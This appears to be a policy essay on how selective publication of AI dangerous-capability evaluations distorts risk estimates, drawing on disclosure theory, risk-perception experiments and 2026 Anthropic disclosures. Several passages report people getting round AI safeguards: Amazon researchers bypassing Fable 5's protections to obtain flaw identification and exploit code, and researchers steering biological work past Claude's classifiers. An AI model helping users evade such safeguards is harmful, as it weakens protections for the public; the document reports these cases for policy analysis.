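Suppose a reader of the second domain has seen 41 published results, six of them alarming. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of alarming results runs from about 7% to 28%. After 4,100 results with the same proportion alarming, it runs from about 13.6% to 15.7%. The reader is now much more confident in an estimate that is still only half the true figure.

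When companies withhold their test methods, the main effect is to make readers' risk estimates less precise. Suppose two companies truthfully report that 60% of novices completed a laboratory task with a model's help. If the first company tested 10 people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. If the second tested 1,000, the range is 57% to 63%. Readers who don't know the number of participants can't tell a strong finding from a weak one. McCaslin and colleagues found that reports on danger tests often don't make clear how much uncertainty the tests' limitations introduce.

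Missing details are common across AI testing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results on AI models, covering ordinary abilities as well as dangerous ones. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one organization had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. A single score published without its methods is therefore a rough guide, even if it was reported honestly.

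Some missing details also bias the estimate. A tester who gives a model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools will usually make it look less capable than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, shows how small shortcomings can compound. A study that gets only 95% of the model's ability in each of nine independent respects captures 63% of the ability overall, and one that gets 90% in each captures 39%. A reader who sees only the score cannot allow for the setup and will probably underestimate the model.

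When a report gives a wide range of possible risks, one official may prepare for the worst while another may wait for better evidence. Both responses are reasonable, so withholding methods could lead to too much action in one country and too little in another. It also makes it harder for either official to show that the other is wrong.

### When withholding does not distort the estimate

A company can remove the bias in the example by rating every model's capabilities in every domain and publishing every rating. Readers then see all 300 alarming verdicts and all 700 reassuring ones, and the company can keep dangerous details private without making one domain look safer than another. OpenAI's ratings for GPT-6.2 come close to this in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Readers still don't learn how far above or below the threshold a model falls, so their estimate of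 the risk is imprecise.

A simple rating may tell the public more than exact scores would. *Coarse Grades*, an economic analysis of certification, finds that sellers of mediocre products are more willing to be graded when the public sees only whether they passed, because they then share a grade with better sellers. Under plausible conditions, the public learns more from the wider participation than it loses by not seeing the scores. An AI company whose model falls just short of a threshold might likewise agree to publish the rating but not the score.

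Ratings prevent distortion only if companies apply them to every domain and keep the meaning of the threshold the same from one model to the next. OpenAI has no rating for persuasion, so readers cannot count its findings in that domain. A company that raises its threshold can publish every rating and still make newer models look safer.

*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, considers an innocent explanation for these omissions. Employees who list the changes may record only the ones they had in mind. The list would then be incomplete without favoring the company. But a reader comparing two ratings still needs to know about every change, whatever the reason for omitting it.

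A duty to publish can also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin note that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the results. An AI company under such a rule could avoid an alarming rating by not running the test that would lead to it. Every test that was run would then be published, but the results would still give a misleading picture of the models' risks.

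Distortion also disappears if readers know the publication rule and the number of tests, and correct for them. This is hard to do in practice. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reviews evidence that unraveling is often incomplete in other markets. For example, makers of healthier foods tend to use voluntary nutrition labels, while makers of less healthy foods often do not. If shoppers assumed the worst about unlabeled foods, most of those makers would have a reason to add a label.

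### Can readers infer one domain from another?

One objection to the distortion hypothesis is that dangerous abilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at planning, programming and using tools may become more dangerous in several domains at once. A reader who sees rapid progress in models' cyber abilities could then infer that their biological abilities are probably improving too, even if nobody publishes those results.

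Ding's model supports part of this argument. In it, an AI company that has found a dangerous ability decides whether to warn the public, and a rival uses the warning to judge how advanced the company is. In Ding's numerical example, 22% of all companies are advanced, compared with 70% of those that have found the danger. After a public warning, the rival puts the chance that the company is advanced at 60%. The rival learns a lot about the company's general progress from the warning, although it contains no performance scores.

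The rival stops at 60% because advanced companies are less likely to warn, since they have more to lose if a competitor speeds up. In the example, 18% of the advanced companies that have found the danger give a public warning, compared with 28% of the others. Anyone who infers general progress from published warnings therefore has to allow for selection too. These results come from a theoretical model, not from measurements of real companies.

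Inferring a model's ability in one domain from its results in another is harder than inferring its general progress. Even within biology, GPT-6.2 Astra improved on some of SecureBio's tests and did worse on others.

The inference is still useful because it should stop a reader from assuming that nothing has changed in a domain with no new results. It is less useful to an official choosing between better defenses for hospital computers and better screening of synthetic DNA, because that choice depends on how the domains differ, and the inference assumes they are similar.

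### Do private results solve the problem?

The other main objection is that policymakers see more than the public does. If officials receive the unpublished results in confidence, a distorted public record may do little harm to policy.

Confidential reporting can bring out much more information. Ding adds a private channel to the numerical example that lets companies warn the people who defend against the danger without alerting rivals. The share of advanced companies that report their findings rises from 18% to 31%, and about a third of those reports are private. Public warnings also become more common, because rivals in the model react to them less often. The chance that a public warning comes from an advanced company stays at 60%, so someone studying only the public warnings could miss how much the defenders had gained.

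But private evidence can be selective too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes what companies might share with outside evaluators about their internal tests, ranging from only assertions about what the company found to full reports and transcripts, possibly redacted or covered by nondisclosure agreements. Officials who get only assertions have little basis for correcting a biased record.

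Suppose that in the second domain, officials privately see 60% of the alarming results and 80% of the reassuring ones. They would conclude that about 24% of tests find a serious ability. That is much more accurate than the public's estimate of 14.6% but still too low, and officials might trust it more than they should because it came from confidential material.

Officials also need other people's support to act. An official who had seen all 300 alarming results would still have to persuade legislators who had seen 60, and could not show them the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers what evaluators working inside AI companies should publish, notes that a company faces no public pressure to fix serious problems if the whole review stays secret. Announcing only that a review took place helps little, since the public still cannot judge whether the company dealt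 with the evaluators' findings.

Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favored a compromise in which the public would see the general insights from risk models and trusted technical bodies would see the sensitive details. In the example, this would correct the public's estimate only if alarming general findings were as likely to be published as reassuring ones.

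## Experiments on how people judge missing and secret information

Disclosure theory predicts what a rational reader would conclude from a missing test result. In experiments, people are less suspicious of missing information than a rational reader would be, yet they give information more weight when they are told it is secret. Other psychologists have studied why some dangers come to mind more easily, or frighten people more, than others that kill just as many. Almost none of this research is about AI, so applying it to danger tests takes some guesswork.

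### Too little suspicion of silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple laboratory game to test whether people treat silence as bad news. A sender with private information could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender revealed. If receivers had assumed the worst about every silent sender, senders would have gained nothing by withholding information.

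Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

To see how much this matters, suppose that none of the students with grade averages from 2.0 to 4.0 has lost a transcript, so none has an innocent reason for silence. Employers are only half as suspicious as they should be, so they assume a silent student's average is midway between the average of all students (3.0) and the true average of the silent ones. The third of the class with averages below about 2.67 then stays silent. These students average 2.33, but employers treat them as if they had 2.67. Unlike the employers who allowed correctly for lost transcripts, these employers overrate the silent students as a group.

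Readers of system cards probably judge missing information worse than the players in the game did. A receiver knew that the sender had information, whereas a reader often can't tell whether a company ran a test. Readers also get little feedback, because withheld danger tests seldom come out later. METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report is an exception, but few voters will have read it.

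### Extra weight for secrets

People react differently to information they are shown when they know it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

Another experiment used two real government papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, that took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers, quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, say they chose at random which paper to describe as previously classified and which as always public. Most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned.

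Participants rated secret information slightly higher in quality than public information, with averages of 7.46 and 6.93 on a scale from 1 to 11 (Richey, 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*). In the remaining experiment, participants rated the same National Security Council document more highly when it was labeled secret, and thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions relied on secret information.

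Van Boven and Judd wrote in The New York Times that people "inflate the value of 'secret' information simply because it is secret". Commenting on Richey's post, Dick Heuer objected that trusting secret information is a mistake only if it is no more accurate than public information, which the experiments did not test. His point is fair for intelligence reports in general, but the researchers assigned the labels at random, so in their experiments the labels were unrelated to the quality of the information. The same is partly true of AI tests, where a company may withhold a result because it is hazardous, commercially valuable or embarrassing, and none of these reasons makes the test better.

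A vague warning about classified biology results might therefore be more persuasive than the same warning with the evidence attached. The experiments support this only indirectly, since participants could read the documents they were judging. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) offers a closer comparison because it studied partly revealed secrets, such as hints from unnamed officials about military action. It uses two survey experiments with nationally representative samples to argue that such hints can raise support for the use of force because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

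So secrecy may strengthen reassurance as well as alarm. An official who cites classified results gains some credibility from the secrecy, whether they say the danger is real or under control. The direction of the error then depends on what officials conclude and whether they are right.

People also judge secrecy by the reason given for it. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes a survey experiment that randomly varied a government's stated reason for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. If people judge AI companies the same way, a company that cites an information hazard will meet less resistance than one that admits to protecting its reputation,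 even if both are hiding the same result.

### Deaths that make the news

The best-known evidence that publicity distorts views of risk comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They were testing the availability heuristic, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This habit usually works because common events are easier to remember, but it fails when something else, such as heavy news coverage, makes rare events memorable.

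The researchers paired up 41 causes of death and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which cause in each pair killed more people. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Other participants estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. For comparison, the researchers counted the deaths that a local newspaper reported on 184 days.

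| Cause of death | Actual US deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Their estimates for some causes were still off after the researchers allowed for this pattern. For example, participants judged homicide to be more common than suicide, when the reverse was true. Of the eight measures the researchers tried, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper correlated most strongly with these remaining errors (0.59 and 0.56 in two groups). In a 1979 companion article, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic reported a similar bias in another newspaper.

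Warning students that publicity and vivid memories could mislead them, and asking them not to let this happen, did not help. The 30 students who got this warning did no better than 22 others who did not. In another test, students tried to improve on earlier participants' wrong answers. Those who had also read an explanation of the bias improved 53.8% of the answers, compared with 52.4% for those who had not. A note in a system card that the public record is incomplete may be equally useless unless it also includes how far off readers are likely to be.

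### Biased newspapers, less biased readers

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original estimates together with two later datasets, from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland, and found that only half of the earlier result held up. In all three countries, the media did give too much attention to dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, and too little to undramatic ones, such as diabetes.

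People's estimates showed the same bias only in the original American data. Across all three datasets, the data were about seven times as likely if people misjudged dramatic and quiet causes equally as they were if people misjudged them differently. Most of the other datasets Pachur found, which had estimates but no media counts, also showed no sign of the bias.

The number of cases people could recall among their own friends, relatives and acquaintances did predict their estimates in all three countries. Pachur suggests that people discount what they remember from the news when they have a source they consider better. *Comparing frequency of online news coverage worldwide mortality and perceived risk* found that online coverage of diseases and injuries correlated with both perceived risk and actual deaths worldwide, so a link between news and perceived risk can exist even when the news reflects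 actual deaths fairly well.

Pachur's result is a serious problem for the distortion hypothesis because it undercuts the claim that lopsided coverage produces lopsided beliefs. But it may not apply to all AI risks. Many people know somebody who has lost money to an online scam or had an account hacked, and can use that knowledge to judge cyber risk. Hardly anybody knows a victim of a biological attack planned with AI, so people may rely more on the news to judge that risk, although this is speculation.

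Pachur also limits the claim to judgments of how often people die from something. News coverage may still affect how worried people are or how risky a technology feels, but the evidence is mixed. One comparison found differences between Americans' and Hungarians' views of risk that matched differences in their news, while a study of changes over time found no link. Experts may be affected as well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), overreliance on AI came eighth among 272 experts' top concerns but 20th by severity, possibly because some risks are more salient than others.

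### Dread and unfamiliarity

People judge risk by more than the number of deaths. In the late 1970s, Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rate the risks of various technologies and activities. Students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while members of another local club ranked it eighth. Experts considered it much less risky than the public did.

Slovic explained such gaps mainly by how much people dread a hazard and how unfamiliar it is. People dread a hazard more when they see it as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and likely to kill those exposed to it. Unfamiliar hazards are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Dread predicted perceived risk better than unfamiliarity did, and people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded most.

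An engineered pandemic scores high on both, so the theory predicts strong concern about AI and biology whether companies publish sixteen pages of results or none. If that is right, publishing more biology test results would do little to change how worried people are.

Dread is not necessarily an error. A person who would pay more to prevent one disaster that kills 10,000 people than to prevent 10,000 separate deaths may care about what a disaster does to a society. Calling that preference a distortion means assuming that only the expected number of deaths should count.

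### Experiments with warnings about AI

Recent experiments have measured how people respond to warnings about AI, but not to the results of danger tests. In the largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI destroying humanity makes people forget about present problems such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none.

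The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the third experiment.

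This is the best experimental evidence on whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another, and it suggests that mostly it does not. If so, publishing many cyber results would raise concern about cyber risks without lowering concern about biological ones. However, participants could rate every risk as serious without having to choose between them. A government that spends more on hospital computers has less left for screening synthetic DNA, so officials could neglect a risk while still rating it as highly as before.

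Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes, which fits poorly with the idea that dread dominates. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Warnings about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. However, neither experiment tested biological risks separately, and an engineered pandemic is easier to picture than extinction by AI.

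Longer exposure may have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if it developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who already knew the subject well changed their minds less. A before-and-after survey can't separate the effect of the information from that of a persuasive speaker, and people who attend such a talk are hardly typical. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) studied how safety arguments shift opinion among 111 AI experts.

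### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people the results of dangerous-capability evaluations and varies how much they see. It would not be hard to run. Each participant would read about the same imaginary model and a test in one of the five domains. The researchers would choose at random which of six descriptions of the test to show:

1. The full result, with numbers and methods.
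2. Only the company's conclusion.
3. A statement that the company withheld the result because it was dangerous to publish.
4. A statement that the company withheld the result for commercial reasons.
5. A statement that nobody ran the test.
6. No mention of the test.

Participants would then estimate the chance that the model has a serious ability, say how worried they are, and divide a fixed budget among the five domains. Unlike rating scales, the budget question would force participants to make trade-offs. Myrick used a similar approach to study covert military action in *Why So Secretive?*, keeping the circumstances and outcomes of a conflict the same and varying only whether the public knew about foreign involvement.

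Combining five domains with six descriptions makes 30 groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups, a study would need about 390 people per group, or nearly 12,000 in total, which is only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

A second task could have a correct answer. Participants would get the published results and the publication rates from the earlier example in which testers seldom publish alarming findings. Someone who ignores the missing results would say that about 15% of tests find a serious ability, and someone who corrects for them would say 30%. The answers would show how far people adjust. Participants should include legislative staff and journalists as well as the general public, because mistakes by those two groups affect policy more.

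### Predictions for each domain

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the older findings give only rough predictions. In the table, "up" means that a habit would make people see more risk than full information would support, and "down" means less. The column on silence is based on the assumption that withheld results are worse than published ones.

| Domain | Silence | Secrecy | Memorable news | Dread and unfamiliarity |
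|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Slightly down, since much is public | Up when officials warn of secret findings | Up | Little effect |
| Biology | Down | Up after a warning, down after a reassurance | Up, if people think of past pandemics | Up |
| Chemistry | Down, if companies ran tests they did not report | Little effect | Down | Up |
| Persuasion | Down | Little effect | Unclear | Little effect |
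| Autonomy | Down | Up or down, depending on the verdict | Up, if people think of films | Up |

The predictions conflict most for biology. Readers should underestimate the risk when a system card never mentions a test, and overestimate it when a warning is based on classified results. Which error they make depends on whether they learn that the hidden result exists and what they hear about it. Reactions to OpenAI's test with two pandemic experts are harder to predict, because the company withheld the findings but published a reassuring conclusion. Secrecy might make that conclusion more convincing, but dread would make people doubt it.

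Dread of poison gas should make people worry more about AI and chemical weapons, while the scarcity of news on the subject should make them worry less. The psychological research doesn't show which effect is stronger. Persuasion is harder for the distortion hypothesis to explain. OpenAI publishes no rating for it, and if people are not suspicious enough of that silence, they should worry too little. Yet Hoes and Gilardi's participants named misinformation among their most pressing concerns. They may have been thinking of false posts they had seen themselves, much as Pachur's participants relied on deaths among people they knew.

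Travers and colleagues studied the secrecy effect with government documents, and it may not extend to companies' secrets. This uncertainty matters a lot for autonomy. When Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, some readers may have assumed that the hidden material was important, and others that the company was protecting itself.

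## Three disclosures and what governments did next

Three disclosures that Anthropic made in 2026 offer a rough substitute for such an experiment. All three came within about five months, under the same US administration. One was about cyber and two were about biology. The comparison is far from perfect because the disclosures were of different kinds. In April the company announced what a model could do, in August it admitted that a safeguard had been off, and in September it described what some of its users had been doing.

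| | Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | Biological filters switched off | Five cases of worrying biological use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 7 | August 14 | September 10 |
| Where it appeared | Its own announcement, a technical post and a 244-page model card | One section of a 186-page risk report | One chapter of a report on all kinds of misuse |
| What readers learned | Details of a few fixed flaws, and totals for the rest | The cause, the number of people and exchanges, and the results of a search for misuse | What each researcher wanted and how far Claude helped |
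| What reporters emphasized | The hacking ability | Misalignment and an unreleased model | The biological cases, amid wider alarm about AI |
| US government response | An executive order eight weeks later | Unclear | Unclear, though Anthropic had told authorities about one case in May |

### The cyber disclosure

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale. It had used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described three examples that maintainers had already fixed. The first flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The second was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The third was a set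 of Linux flaws that the model combined to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld their details. Readers could check a few examples but not its very large claim. Many found the examples convincing. The software developer Simon Willison wrote the same day that restricting the model "sounds necessary" (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). A *Forbes* column the next day, Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026), called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* told security professionals that the gap between finding a bug and exploiting it was now much narrower.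 The story reached the White House despite the doubts of Schneier and of OpenAI's chief executive.

The main events of the next three months, with dates mostly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), were:

- April 7: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives access to its partners in Project Glasswing.
- May 22: *Politico* publishes a draft executive order on AI and security.
- June 2: President Trump signs an order that is nearly identical to the draft, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.
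- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gives Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.
- June 12: The US government bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic cannot check nationality in real time, so it cuts off everyone.
- June 26: The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations.
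- June 30: The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day.

Press accounts often confuse the models. Some say that the government took "Mythos" offline, which sounds like Mythos Preview, the model from April. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) states that the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Mythos Preview was unaffected. The shutdown lasted 18 days, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports, but Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) rounds this down to two weeks.

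### What set off the June order

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order of June 12 unprecedented. The order came three days after the models' release and followed a report that officials had learned of, not a published danger test. In the report, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

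Anthropic described the finding as minor. It said that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders had no government explanation to compare with the company's. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

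Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards.

The most drastic government action in the three episodes followed a private report about a safeguard. The April publicity may still have mattered, because it had led officials to see this family of models as dangerous. Officials might have responded to a similar report about a less famous model with only a phone call.

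### What the executive order covers

The executive order of June 2 is a better test of how the April disclosure affected policy. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the *Federal Register*, closely follows the problem Anthropic had described, that AI could find software flaws faster than people could fix them. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, with the voluntary help of AI companies, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directed the government's cybersecurity agency to give organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to defensive tools.

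Within 60 days, agencies also had to design classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order ruled out using this system to create a compulsory license.

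The White House has refused to release its testing framework, so it is unclear whether the framework covers anything besides hacking. The order does not mention biology or chemistry. The withheld document is dated July 31, a day before the order's deadline, so it is probably the framework the order called for. If so, a model qualifies for review because of its cyber abilities. Officials could have added other dangers, but the order did not require them to.

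It is harder to say how much of this came from publication. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), by two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the administration's interest in AI risks to warnings from large companies that had early access to the model. Anthropic was also talking to officials by the time of its announcement, and later said it had worked closely with them while they developed the order. Officials therefore had plenty of private evidence and might have acted on it even if Anthropic had published nothing.

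On May 22, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues published a second set of measurements of the model's hacking ability in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had already published its own assessments, so an official who distrusted Anthropic could check the company's claims against those of a government tester. Nobody could do this for Anthropic's later disclosures about biology.

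### Eleven months without biological filters

On August 14 Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers it uses to block dangerous biological requests had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to converse with its models and rate the answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

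The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. The company acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have been hired.

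Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. The search is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on an AI model recognizing harmful requests, including disguised ones.

The company also changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The February report had given readers too low an estimate. Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap, so secrecy did not cause the error.

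Constantin considered the filter failure more serious than Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, but wrote that Axios and most other outlets emphasized the estimate. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) led with the existence of a model more capable than Mythos 5. These articles appeared within a day of the risk report, too early to record any official response, and it is unclear whether governments did anything about the filters.

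The coverage does not fit the distortion hypothesis well. Anthropic described a biological risk in detail, with exact figures and an embarrassing explanation, yet most reporters emphasized another risk, so withheld information cannot be the reason. The way a company presents a finding may affect attention more than the amount of detail it gives. The April announcement had a memorable name, a dozen famous companies behind it and one main message, while the filter failure was in the fourth section of a 186-page document that also revealed a secret model.

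Even so, in June the government had forced a company to withdraw a model over one narrow way around its cyber safeguards. The August disclosure concerned biological safeguards that had been missing altogether for tens of thousands of people. But the fault had ended four months earlier and had never affected the general public, so an emergency order would have had nothing to stop. Governments could still have asked whether other companies had made the same mistake.

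Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found some of the new information alarming, but he noted that the company did not have to disclose it, and the document as a whole somewhat reassured him. He also thought it odd that the company had left cyber out of the main threats the report analyzed. In the summer of 2026, the government's order covered cyber but not biology, the reverse of Anthropic's main risk assessment.

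### Five biological cases with the names removed

On September 10, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company said it knew of no other private firm that had published such evidence. It did not accuse the researchers of intending harm, and some of the work could just as well lead to vaccines or painkillers.

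1. A group sought help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the work as civilian, but a military institute was to carry it out. Claude's classifiers blocked the request. The platform that the group was using later began sending such requests to other companies' more permissive models.
2. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they had mostly given clerical help.
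3. A customer of an illicit reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour. It was for research on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the classifiers did not block it.
4. A researcher built a catalog of venom molecules and software to optimize them. The project aimed at new medicines, but some of its targets were paralytic.
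5. A researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

Claude's classifiers let through most of the work on venoms and toxins because they were designed to stop novices from making known weapons of mass destruction, not to assess what a professional might do with a new molecule. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it had vetted.

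Unlike test scores, these cases show what people try to do with a model, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the company did not say how many of the rest worried it. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were evading its controls, not as a sign that a biological threat aided by Claude was imminent.

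The same document contains some of the best evidence that disclosure norms differ by domain, because the company, the date and the kind of event were the same in every chapter. In the chapter on hacking, Anthropic linked one operation to Russian espionage, gave an operator's online nickname and listed the malware. In the chapter on conventional weapons, it placed three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the chapter on biology, it withheld the countries, the institutions, and many details of the organisms and techniques.

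Anthropic said it omitted identifying details mainly to protect the people involved, rather than because the information was dangerous. They were working scientists, and naming them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. That is a fair reason to omit names, though it applies less to criminal hackers. It is a weaker reason to omit countries, since some of the weapons engineers also had ordinary jobs and Anthropic named their countries. A government deciding where to direct its diplomacy would want to know whether the five cases came from one country or five.

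Reporters paid attention this time. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) made the cases the main news in their Axios article, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. The timing helped. A story carried by the broadcaster WDBO noted that an Anthropic researcher had announced his resignation two days earlier over concerns that AI companies were acting irresponsibly. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios that the public needed to know somebody was reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

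As with the filters, it is unclear what governments did next. Anthropic had shared part of the disclosure, its findings on the chikungunya group, with authorities in May, months before the public heard of it. Any response to that case could have begun, and even finished, in that time.

### Did the cyber disclosure produce cyber institutions?

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks the response to Mythos has left the government badly prepared for biological threats. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), published by *War on the Rocks* in July, she argues that the Mythos disclosure alarmed the national security community, which responded with new directives and structures for cyber threats. She expects other dangerous abilities to follow, probably including biological ones. In her view, the new structures do not suit biological threats,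 because assessing those depends much more on classified intelligence, which government and industry have no established way to exchange.

Besides the June 2 order, Hersman points to a presidential memorandum of June 5. It gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies on matters such as threat intelligence and joint testing. Hersman thinks the memorandum, like the order, focuses on cybersecurity, and wants the government to add a permanent center for sharing information about biological and other weapons.

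Biology has no comparable standing channel. Anthropic did manage to tell authorities about the chikungunya case, but no arrangement set out whom it should contact, what it could legally send or what it would hear back. Hersman explains that laws against spreading weapons knowledge can expose a company to criminal liability for passing on its findings, so saying nothing may be safer. Companies that share information about cyber threats have had legal protection since 2015, so reporting a biological danger, even in private, is legally riskier than reporting a software flaw.

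That difference is also a problem for the causal part of Hersman's argument. Cybersecurity had information-sharing centers, a dedicated federal agency and a protective statute long before Mythos. A White House that needs to act within weeks gives the work to existing offices. The April disclosure probably explains why the government acted in 2026, while these older institutions explain much of how it acted.

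### Reasons the response might be right

Officials with full information about every domain might still have acted on cyber first, partly because cyberattacks happen all the time, including against governments. Anthropic's September report describes hackers who used Claude to steal more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority, and others who took data from thousands of organizations through a single software supplier. The report's biology chapter describes no victims.

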